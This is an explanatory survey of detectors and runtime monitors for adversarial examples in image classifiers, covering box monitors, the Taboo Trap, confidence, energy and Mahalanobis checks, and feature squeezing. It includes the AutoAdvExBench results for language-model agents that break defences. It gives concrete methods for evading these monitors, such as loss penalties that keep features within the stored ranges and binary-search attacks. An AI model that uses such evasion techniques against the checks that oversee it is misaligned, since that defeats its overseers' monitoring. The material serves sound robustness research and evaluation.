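Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew how it had been trained but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had reported, often because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which reads a network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, it caught 81% while refusing 28% of clean images. Against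 the attacker who knew everything, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The developers of these detectors had rarely tried to attack them as an informed opponent would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore required anyone proposing a defence to attempt an adaptive attack on it. The evaluator must attack the defence after the developer has fully specified it, and must attack the new version if the developer then changes it.

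Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still bypassed all thirteen defences they examined, using only existing techniques, even though leading machine-learning conferences had accepted every one. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an older defence without tailoring it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues also found no single attack strategy that would have worked on all thirteen.

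Two of the thirteen cases concern additions to adversarial training, and in both the addition reduced robustness. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradients nearly useless. Its developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained version, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image. The other defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The robust accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell from about 50% to 32%, while the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. The added component probably also weakened the attack used in training, so the network was trained on images that were too easy.

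These counts make the history look worse than it is. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to reduce every defence's accuracy to zero, and they stress that some of the underlying ideas may still help. But in a 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues describe a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them, and they find no defence that combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

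### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) proposed a detector that seemed impossible to evade. The detector applies two tests to every input.

The noise test adds slight random noise to the image and refuses it if the classifier's confidences change too much. An adversarial example just across the decision boundary tends to fail this test, because noise can push it back over the boundary. The distance test attacks the image and refuses it if the label takes too many steps to change. The label of an ordinary photograph changes after a few steps, while that of an adversarial example deep inside the wrong class takes more. Moving an adversarial example deeper into the wrong class therefore helps it pass the noise test but makes it fail the distance test, and moving it closer to the boundary does the reverse.

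The developers tried an adaptive attack whose loss summed four terms: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise and two for closeness to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could satisfy all four at once, and suspected that the first term outweighed the other three.

They also noticed that, at one budget, the published success rate for PGD was 8.5% with the usual loss and over 32% with a margin-based loss. The two normally differ by a few points at most. The code had omitted the sign operation from PGD's steps, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The gradient can be 1 when the classifier is undecided but 0.00001 or less when it is confident, in which case the attack barely moved. The distance test had the same error, which made its step count a poor measure of distance. The detector might have worked better without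 it.

Tramèr and colleagues then dispensed with the combined loss.

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example within the budget.
2. Draw a straight line from the original image to this example. Every image on the line is also within the budget.
3. Try the image halfway along.
4. If it passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, move back towards the original. If it is close enough but fails the noise test, move towards the adversarial example.
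5. Halve the remaining interval and repeat until an image passes both tests. If one fails both, start again with a new adversarial example.

Suppose the image halfway along is too deep in the wrong class and the image a quarter of the way along is too sensitive to noise. The attack next tries the image three eighths of the way along, which may pass both tests. An earlier version of the attack tried 1,000 evenly spaced points. It sometimes missed a usable point very near the original image, and it was slow because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate.

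The binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images on either dataset. Most clean photographs are both stable under noise and close to the decision boundary, so the detector's thresholds have to accept images with both properties. The defence relied on no adversarial example having both, but an attacker only has to find one that falls within the thresholds. Tighter thresholds would leave fewer such examples but would also refuse more clean images.

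### Language models as evaluators

Adapting an attack to each defence takes expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations persist. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language-model agents can do this work. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations taken from research code, covering 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered by no more than a fixed amount. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

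The researchers divided the task into four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, take one gradient step and extend this to many steps. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures occurred in the first two stages, before the attack itself. No model succeeded on any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

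The latest results are in the July 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises and 30% of the research implementations. All the agents together broke 87% and 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. These figures predate the much stronger agents of 2026, so they are best read as a lower limit on what automated evaluation can do.

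They are also hard to read as a score out of 100, because even a perfect agent could not break some of the implementations by the benchmark's definition. These are adversarially trained networks that keep more than half of their clean accuracy under the best known attacks. In the first version's results, for example, the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES fell only from 85.4% to 57.2%.

Results vary widely between detectors. Several agents reduced the accuracy of BAARD, a detector with three successive checks, from 94.1% to zero. No agent broke "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", which Tramèr and colleagues had defeated five years earlier. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust. Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because the benchmark may use simplified versions of the original defences or run them with poor settings.

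### What counts as success

An ordinary classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under attack. A detector can also refuse an input, so its score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals.

A sensible definition penalises the system for refusing a clean image but not for refusing an attacked one. An image counts towards robust accuracy with refusal if the system accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and no attack tried produces a version that it accepts and labels wrongly. End-to-end evasion is the share of test images that the system accepts and labels correctly when clean, but for which an attack produces a version that it accepts and labels wrongly.

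The developer must fix a threshold in advance on clean images to measure both numbers. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Bryniarski and colleagues use 5%, as do Tramèr and colleagues for asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class. Detection accuracy alone is ambiguous, because a detector with 60% accuracy could catch a useful share of attacks with no false alarms or refuse a large share of clean images.

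In an invented test, the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The detector refuses 50 images, 40 that the classifier labelled correctly and 10 that it labelled wrongly. Of the 950 accepted images, 860 have correct labels and 90 have wrong ones.

The evaluator first runs PGD against the classifier alone, and the attack changes the predicted label of 400 of the 860 images. The detector refuses 360 of those altered images, a detection rate of 90%, so 40 attacks succeed.

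An adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together then finds an accepted wrong answer for 250 of the 860 images. The 40 images from the first attack still count, because a real attacker could use either method. If 10 of them are among the 250, the total is 280.

| Outcome for each test image | PGD on the classifier alone | Both attacks, best result per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector refuses the clean image | 50 | 50 |
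| Clean image accepted with a wrong label | 90 | 90 |
| Attack gets an accepted wrong label | 40 | 280 |
| System holds | 820 | 580 |

Robust accuracy with refusal falls from 82% in the first column to 58% in the second, and end-to-end evasion rises from 4% to 28%, although both columns use the same classifier, detector and threshold. The 90% detection rate was measured on the 400 images that one attack produced. Each of those images has many neighbours within the budget, and the adaptive attacker searches among them for one that the detector accepts. So an evaluator cannot apply the 90% rate to the 400 images that the classifier gets wrong and predict that 40 attacks will succeed.

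To measure the detector's contribution, the evaluator also needs the classifier's score without it. Suppose PGD would fool the classifier on 20 of the 40 correctly labelled images that the detector refused when clean. The classifier alone then fails under attack on 420 of the 900 images it labelled correctly, which gives it a robust accuracy of 48%. Adding the detector raises this by 10 percentage points, rather than the 34 suggested by the first test.

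Dropping the 50 refused clean images from the test would make the system look even better, with a robust accuracy of 580 out of 950, or 61%. The distortion grows with the number of refusals. A detector that refuses every input has an end-to-end evasion of zero and a perfect true positive rate, but the system never returns a prediction.

The definition is still lenient because it counts refusing an attacked image as a success. Where an attacker gains from refusals, as with the car that stops in traffic, the evaluator should count a success only if the system accepts the attacked image and labels it correctly. Under this stricter rule, adding a detector can never raise robust accuracy above the classifier's own, because refusing an image the classifier mislabels is still a failure, and refusing one it labels correctly adds a failure.

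## What can a range check on inputs and features catch?

Range checks are the simplest detectors to build, because they only compare each quantity with stored limits. A range check on pixels catches broken images but hardly any adversarial examples. Checking the network's internal features catches a fair share of careless attacks, but the evidence so far suggests that an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them.

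### Pixel values

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the attacker can change it by at most 8. The attacked pixel lies between 112 and 128, where every value is legal, so a range check can't detect the change.

A stricter check compares the pixel with its usual value in images of the predicted class. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe the standard measure for internal features, the z-score, and it works for pixels too:

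z = (v − μ) / σ,

where v is the new value, μ the average of the training values and σ their standard deviation. The usual rule refuses anything with a z-score below −3 or above 3, because 99.7% of the values in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution lie between those limits.

Suppose the pixel averages 110 in images of cats, with a standard deviation of 60. When the attacker raises it from 120 to 128, its z-score goes from 0.17 to 0.30, but the rule needs a z-score of 3 to refuse an input. This pixel can never trigger the rule, because the limits are −70 and 290 and pixel values only run from 0 to 255. Storing the smallest and largest training values instead would help little. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so most pixels are probably almost black in one image and almost white in another.

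A range check catches malformed files, such as an image with missing values, or one with values up to 255 when the network expects values up to 1. Sensor faults take a little more work. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) counts black images and images with many shifted pixels among the severe faults, because no label for such an image means much. But every pixel of a black image is within the allowed range, so the developer has to check a property of the whole image, such as its average brightness. If clean images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 25 (invented figures), a black image has a z-score of −4.8 and the check rejects it. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 can move the average by only 8, about a third of a standard deviation.

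Whole-image checks can also catch large patches if the colours are extreme. A pure black and white patch covering a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image sets 768 of the 3,072 values to exactly 0 or 255, which is probably rare in ordinary photographs. An attacker who knows about this check can use dark and light grey instead.

More detailed pixel statistics have not solved the problem. Orthogonal PGD, for example, nearly always got past the steganalysis detector, which compares neighbouring pixels.

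### Box monitors

Range checks are more promising in the deeper layers of a network than on the input pixels. A small change to the pixels has to become a large change in the class scores somewhere in the network, and the features near the output are fewer than the pixels and carry more information about what is in the picture.

A simple check applies the z-score rule to each feature, but false alarms accumulate. If each of 40 independent features exceeds its limits in 0.27% of clean images, the rule refuses about 10% of clean images. Cheng and colleagues describe a variant that refuses an input only when more than a set number of features, such as two, are out of range. They also warn that the 99.7% figure assumes a Gaussian distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard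 deviations of the mean.

Box monitors make no assumption about the distribution. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build one as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the features in a layer near the output. Keep only the images that the network labels correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar feature vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum of every feature. These limits define a box with as many dimensions as the layer has features.

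When a new image arrives, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class that the network predicts. It accepts the image if the features fall inside any of them. If the monitor watches several layers, the features at every layer must pass this check.

Their worked example has two features per image. Four training images of one class have the features (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. If the network gives this label to a new image with features (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts it. It rejects an image with the same label and features (0.02, 0.30), even though these would be normal for the example's other class. Storing separate ranges for each class helps because an adversarial example must then fall within the ranges for its new label, not just those for some class.

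The monitor never refuses a correctly labelled image that the developer used to build it, but it can raise false alarms on new images. If a box was built from n training images, a new image from the same source falls outside the stored range of a given feature with a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). This is because its value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. With 84 features and 5,000 images in a single box, false alarms therefore affect at most 3.4% of clean images. With 900 images, the limit is 19%. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with German traffic signs, where most classes have fewer than 1,000 training images, and they enlarged the boxes by 10% to compensate. For handwritten digits, an enlargement of 9% removed the false alarms in one test.

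They designed the monitor to detect novelty, meaning images of classes the network never learned. They trained networks on some of the classes in four datasets and then tested them on all the classes. The monitor detected unfamiliar classes well and took less than a millisecond per image, but nobody was trying to evade it. They also tried following the box monitor with a minimum-confidence rule, a simple plausibility check, and found no combination that did better. They suggest this may be because a confidence threshold is itself a kind of box, with limits on only one output.

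### Box monitors against adversarial examples

Ferreira and colleagues tested a box monitor with a small network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the monitor flagged 84% of the attacked images, but its false positive rate was 92%, so it did worse than chance. On traffic signs, it flagged every image. The monitor also lowered performance when there was no attack. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the network scored 0.96 on clean traffic signs alone and 0.64 with the monitor, which rejected many correct predictions.

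These results may understate how well the method works. The benchmark's version compresses the features into two dimensions before drawing the boxes, whereas the original algorithm stores a range for every feature in the layer. Compression removes most of the limits an input could violate and may also explain some of the false alarms.

In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) tested the full algorithm on handwritten digits. They ran standard attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor on 100 images, and most of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the monitor. The features near the output largely determine the label, so an attack that gets the label "7" has to produce features that the network associates with a 7, and these often lie within the usual range for that digit. Using two or three boxes per class instead of one caught more of the attacks, while enlarging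 the boxes to reduce false alarms let more through.

The researchers then took the rejected images made with the fast gradient sign method and searched for further small changes that would bring them inside a box. They report success on all 300 images. However, they had to drop the requirement that the label stay wrong, so some of the final images may have returned to their correct labels. The result shows that an attacker can move an image into the boxes, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker can fool both the classifier and the monitor.

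They also ran the attack in reverse, making small changes that pushed legitimate images out of their boxes without changing the label. In a face recognition system, this would lock out a legitimate user. A range check is easy to attack this way because it refuses an input if even one feature is outside its limits.

### The Taboo Trap

A box monitor checks a trained network without changing it. The Taboo Trap, by Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), instead trains the network to keep its activations within limits that the developer has chosen. Clean images then exceed the limits less often, which makes any excess more suspicious.

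1. Run the training images through the network and record the largest activation (feature value) that each image causes in each layer.
2. Set a limit for each layer at a chosen percentile of these maxima.
3. Train the network further with a penalty for every activation above its layer's limit, in addition to the usual loss.
4. In use, refuse any image that causes an activation above the limit.

The final step uses only comparisons, so it suits cheap devices with little computing power. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the trap caught, at false positive rates below 1%. Budgets are on the 0–1 scale. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

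| Attack | Digits, small network | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| One step, budget 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| One step, budget 0.08 | 73% | 30% | 91% |
| One step, budget 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, budget 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, five steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, falls between the first two rows, where the trap caught between 1% and 16% of one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. The high detection rates come from budgets more than twice as large. At those budgets, the attack pushes the image far into the wrong class, and some activations become unusually high. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the activations are still normal, and the trap misses nearly all of its images.

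None of these attacks took the trap into account. Shumailov and colleagues concede that iterative attacks such as DeepFool, or PGD with a search for the smallest sufficient budget, can break it. They say they aim to reject attacks that need little computation and could be run against many devices at once, rather than these more demanding ones. For that purpose, a check that adds no computation and raises few false alarms is useful.

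They use a secret key to defend against an attacker who knows the design. The developer can limit different layers, or allow only certain bands of activation, such as 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, and can give each product its own rule. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle, because only the key is secret. Three such rules, tested on handwritten digits, detected 61% to 94% of PGD examples and 1% to 12% of DeepFool examples. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further in *Sitatapatra*, which uses keys to make networks differ enough that adversarial examples transfer poorly between them. When the system detects an adversarial example, it can usually identify the device on which the attacker developed the example.

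A key offers weaker protection when the attacker has the network itself. Training has pushed the activations on clean images below the limits, so an attacker can roughly estimate each layer's highest activations by running a few thousand ordinary photographs through the network. An adversarial image that keeps its activations slightly below those values would then pass a simple upper limit, even if the attacker doesn't know the key. Shumailov and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

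### Which guarantee?

The proof in Cheng (2020), *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, is about false alarms, not attack detection. Cheng had used a monitor on a vehicle on a laboratory race track and found that small changes in lighting set it off, although nothing was wrong.

The developer can fix this by widening the stored ranges in advance. For each training image, the developer computes the lowest and highest value each feature could take if every pixel value changed by up to Δ, and stores those bounds instead of the feature's actual value. For example, suppose a feature equals 0.5 times one pixel minus 0.3 times another, and the pixel values are 0.6 and 0.2. The feature is then 0.24. If each pixel can change by 0.03, the feature can be anywhere from 0.216 to 0.264, and the monitor's range must include that whole interval. In a deep network, the developer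 passes such intervals from layer to layer. The resulting bounds are safe but often much wider than necessary.

An alarm therefore guarantees that no training image lies within Δ of the input in every pixel value. On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal images, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before.

If the developer sets Δ to 8/255, the monitor has to accept every adversarial example that PGD makes from a training image within that budget. This is true whatever label the network assigns, because Cheng's monitor stores one range per feature for all classes together. A version with separate ranges for each class could still reject some of these images, since an altered cat image labelled "dog" would have to fit the ranges for dogs.

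*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) extends the Taboo Trap to guarantee detection of adversarial inputs of certain ℓ∞ sizes, under an assumption its developers consider reasonable. No detector can guarantee this and also guarantee to accept every change of the same size to the same images, unless none of those changes is adversarial. A developer who wants a range check to tolerate changes in lighting, sensor noise and compression has to accept that some attacks of the same size will also pass.

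### Staying inside the box

Once the attacker knows the limits, a range check becomes one more constraint in the search for an adversarial example. Let hᵢ be the i-th feature and mᵢ and Mᵢ its stored minimum and maximum. The attacker can add this penalty to the loss:

Σᵢ [ max(0, hᵢ(x + δ) − Mᵢ) + max(0, mᵢ − hᵢ(x + δ)) ].

The penalty is zero when every feature is in range. Otherwise, its gradient shows how to change the pixels to bring the features back into range. Suppose a feature ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 in photographs of dogs, and plain PGD drives it to 1.9. The attacker has to bring it down by 0.5, which lowers the model's confidence in "dog" somewhat, but PGD usually produces far more confidence than the attack needs. Unlike some of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke, a range check has no randomness or long procedure to obstruct the gradient.

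The attacker can also imitate the features of a real dog photograph that the check accepts. The match doesn't have to be close, because a range check accepts any feature values within its limits, including combinations that no photograph has ever produced.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measured how much of a box around feature values can be empty, using an example of five images with two features each. In three images the first feature is at most 0.2 and the second at least 0.5, while in the other two the first is at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.3. A single box around all five also accepts an image with 0.9 in both features, which is far from all of them. Splitting the images into these two clusters gives two smaller boxes. These touch seven of the 25 cells (28%) in a grid laid over the large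 box and fill 12.5% of its area.

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If a cluster's box is half as wide as the class's box in each of 40 features, it fills about one trillionth of the volume. Small changes to a photograph may not reach most of the remaining space, but an attacker needs only one reachable point in it. When the researchers tested a digit classifier's monitors on pictures of clothing, they saw few false alarms but a very large number of missed images, which they attributed to boxes that were too coarse. Smaller clusters caught more, but if each cluster contained a single training image, the monitor would reject practically every new image.

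Another remedy is to check the features jointly. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two features that normally rise and fall together. An input with one high and the other low can pass both individual checks and still be very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance, which generalises the z-score, accounts for such correlations. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95, an input two standard deviations above average in both is at a distance of 2.0 from the mean, while an input two above in one and two below in the other is at 12.6.

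This rules out much of the empty space but gives the attacker another smooth quantity to minimise. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. The detector caught every image from an attacker who did not know about it. After the attacker added a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, it caught none, and the attack still achieved its goal at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to different data, did no better, so the attacker only had to know the type of detector. The changes were very large, with an ℓ2 norm of about 12 compared with RobustBench's budget of 0.5. Evasion might be harder for an attacker restricted to small changes.

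*TriScore* (2026) reports a similar attack on its own, more elaborate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector combines an energy score, computed from the class scores, with probes of the decision boundary and a test of whether the prediction stays the same when the image is transformed. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each of four networks misclassified and the detector accepted, again with 5% false positives. As before, λ is the weight on evading the detector.

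| Network | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 21.6 |

On Swin-T, the attack's success rate rises from 16% to 99% when it is designed to evade the detector as well. A weight of 4 puts too much emphasis on evasion, and an evaluator who tried only that setting would have concluded that the system stops at least three quarters of attacks. The images built to evade *TriScore* also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not been tuned to any of them.

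## Can plausibility checks on predictions catch what range checks miss?

Plausibility checks on predictions catch some attacks that range checks miss, at least when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. DeepFool, for example, changes an image only until it is just past the decision boundary. The Taboo Trap, a range check, caught only 3% to 5% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, caught 77% by comparing the classifier's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it. The comparison is rough, because the networks differed and feature squeezing rejected about 5% of clean images, while the trap rejected fewer than 1%. Attackers who know about a plausibility check can usually satisfy it, although some checks force them to make much larger changes to the image.

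### Confidence and energy

The simplest check accepts an image only if the classifier's highest confidence reaches a threshold τ:

max_k p_k(x) ≥ τ, with p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the score for class k. An energy check uses the same scores but skips the division:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The energy check rejects an image if its energy is above a threshold. The model usually gives at least one class a high score on a clean image, which makes the energy low. The earlier cat picture, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, has a confidence of 66% and an energy of −2.4. If all three scores were 5 points higher, the confidence would still be 66%, but the energy would be −7.4. The energy check therefore uses the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards.

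An attack that raises the wrong class's score already does most of what is needed to pass both the confidence check and the energy check. In a ten-class network, a margin of 4.4 over every other class guarantees a confidence of at least 90%, and PGD often produces much larger margins. The energy is never higher than minus the top score, so if the energy threshold is −6, any image that gives the wrong class a score of at least 6 will pass.

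Checking for low confidence can catch attacks that aren't tuned to produce confident errors. The networks that Xu and colleagues tested had an average confidence of over 92% on clean CIFAR-10 images and over 99% on handwritten digits. One-step attacks and DeepFool often produced much less confident errors, so the researchers tuned the attacks towards high confidence where they could, to make them harder to reject. Attackers can do the same, and in tests from 2026, 97% to 100% of successful adversarial examples got past thresholds on confidence or energy.

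### Agreement with similar training images

The label "dog" is more believable if the training images most similar to the input also show dogs. The developer can measure this by finding the k nearest training images and computing

a(x) = (number of these k images with the predicted label) / k.

If 9 of the 100 nearest images show dogs and most of the others show cats, the agreement for "dog" is 9%, and the check would reject the image at any sensible threshold.

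How well the check works depends largely on how the developer measures distance. An attacker can hardly change the pixel distances between images, because photographs of different things are usually much further apart than the attack budget. But pixel distances mostly reflect colours and backgrounds. A clean photograph of a dog on grass may have deer and horses as its nearest neighbours, so the check would raise many false alarms. Distances between internal features reflect the content of the picture better, but an attack that pushes an image towards the label "dog" also moves its features closer to those of real dogs.

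To satisfy a neighbour check on features, the attacker has to reach a region where most of the training images belong to the class the model wrongly predicts. This is harder than satisfying a box monitor, which also accepts the empty corners of its boxes. Counting neighbours gives the attacker no useful gradient, but an attacker who wants the label "dog" can choose a real dog photograph that has many other dog images near it in feature space and match its features.

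### Predictions on altered copies

Feature squeezing is based on the idea that an adversarial change often depends on fine detail, while the content of a photograph mostly doesn't. Xu and colleagues simplify the image in several ways and run the classifier on each copy. Rounding the colours to fewer levels removes small changes spread over many pixels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. Non-local means, another smoothing method, averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

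If q_j(x) is the j-th simplified copy, the suspicion score is

s(x) = max_j Σ_k | p_k(x) − p_k(q_j(x)) |.

The sum ranges from 0 to 2 and equals twice the share of confidence that moves from one class to another. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked picture confidences of 10% for cat, 85% for dog and 5% for frog, and gives a smoothed copy 70%, 25% and 5%. Confidence in "dog" falls by 60 points and confidence in "cat" rises by 60, so the sum is 1.2. This is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the system rejects the image.

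That threshold is lenient, since it accepts an image even when up to 57% of the confidence shifts. A lower threshold would reject too many ordinary photographs, because smoothing also harms predictions on them. A 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Squeezing barely affects predictions on handwritten digits, so the threshold for them could be as low as 0.0029.

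The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each dataset's best combination of squeezers caught. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Basic iterative method | 98% | 55% | 64% |
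| DeepFool | – | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| All attacks tested | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| *Clean images refused* | *4%* | *5%* | *8%* |

The overall detection rate of 85% on CIFAR-10 depends on the mix of attacks, most of which are designed to make small changes. The oldest and crudest attack evades detection four times out of five. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers work well against small perturbations but leave larger ones partly intact. The Taboo Trap was better at detecting large perturbations than small ones, so the two kinds of check are worth trying together.

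An attacker who knows about feature squeezing needs an image that gets the same wrong label, with similar confidence, before and after every squeeze. He et al. searched for such images by following the gradients of the original and the smoothed copy together. Rounding colours has no useful gradient, so they left the colour-rounded copy out of the gradient but still computed its score after each step. They also restarted the search from several random points. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The table gives the average ℓ2 change they needed.

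| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Median smoothing (2 × 2) | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the detector had an average suspicion score of 0.17, lower than the 0.23 of the clean photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the detector with both squeezers was easier to evade than colour reduction alone. This is odd because an image that passes the detector will nearly always keep its wrong label when its colours are reduced, so the smallest change that defeats colour reduction alone should be no larger than the smallest that evades the detector. The search against colour reduction had no gradient through the rounding and probably missed smaller changes. The smallest change needed to evade the defence may therefore be lower than either figure.

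Xu and colleagues replied that the attack had been tested against a much looser threshold than theirs. They ran it on their own digit classifier with their threshold of 0.0029, and it succeeded for 68% of images when any wrong label counted and for 24% when the target was the least likely label. Many of the resulting images were unrecognisable, with single pixels changing by about 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

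This suggests that the tight threshold makes the attack harder, but the 1% figure is weak evidence. An attack that minimises the ℓ2 norm isn't designed to keep individual pixel changes small, and clipping its results is less effective than searching within the ℓ∞ budget from the start. The attack also still had no gradient through the rounding. The reply covers only digits, where nearly all pixels are black or white and squeezing works best.

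They also tried choosing the cut-off between black and white at random for each input. The share of attacks that produced any wrong label fell from 68% to 17%, but it rose to 47% when the attacker prepared for three different cut-offs at once.

Feature squeezing can also clean up an adversarially trained classifier's inputs rather than reject them. Xu and colleagues rounded pixels to black or white before passing them to a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained at a budget of 0.3. Against PGD with a budget of 0.4, this classifier was right 14.8% of the time without rounding and 94.2% with it. An ordinary classifier with rounding was right 87.6% of the time. Rounding removes most of the attack because a change of 0.4 can't push a pure black or white pixel across the cut-off at 0.5. Colour photographs have far more pixels near a cut-off, and the attack in this test was not designed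 to account for the rounding.

### Known facts about labels

Some classifiers give a picture several labels at once, such as "cat" and "animal", with a separate confidence for each. A developer can then check the labels against known facts. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, write the facts as logical rules and turn each rule into a penalty. For the rule "if A and B, then C", the penalty is

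p_A · p_B · (1 − p_C).

Each rule's penalty is close to 1 if the classifier is confident of A and B but not of C, and close to 0 otherwise. The system adds up the penalties, weighted by rule, and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold.

Their main illustration has four labels and four rules: cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, vehicles are not animals, and every picture has at least one of the four labels. The confidences below are invented, and every rule has a weight of 1.

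| Picture | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Motorbike, attacked to get "cat" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Motorbike, attacked to fit the rules too | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the second row, most of the penalty comes from the rule that cats are animals, which contributes 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. In the third row, the attacker has raised the score for "animal" and lowered the scores for both vehicle labels, and a check with a threshold of, say, 0.2 would accept the image.

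The same method can protect a classifier that returns only one label. The network predicts extra labels internally, such as "mammal" or "black stripes", and uses them for the check without showing them to the user. The check then requires extra training, because the network has to learn these labels as well.

Melacci and colleagues tested the rules on images of animals, on images of objects and their parts, and on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broader categories. They set the threshold to refuse about 10% of clean validation images. Against attackers who did not know the rules, refusal clearly improved accuracy when every refused attack was counted as correct. It helped least on CIFAR-100, where the rules only connect each class with its category. The attacks often raised the wrong class and its matching category together, so the predictions still satisfied the rules.

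Refusal helped much less against attackers who knew the rules and added the penalty to their loss. Using more of the animal rules improved the defence against uninformed attackers, but there was no clear trend against informed ones. Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know the rules. That may be true of rules drawn from a company's internal records, but an attacker can easily guess a rule like "cats are animals".

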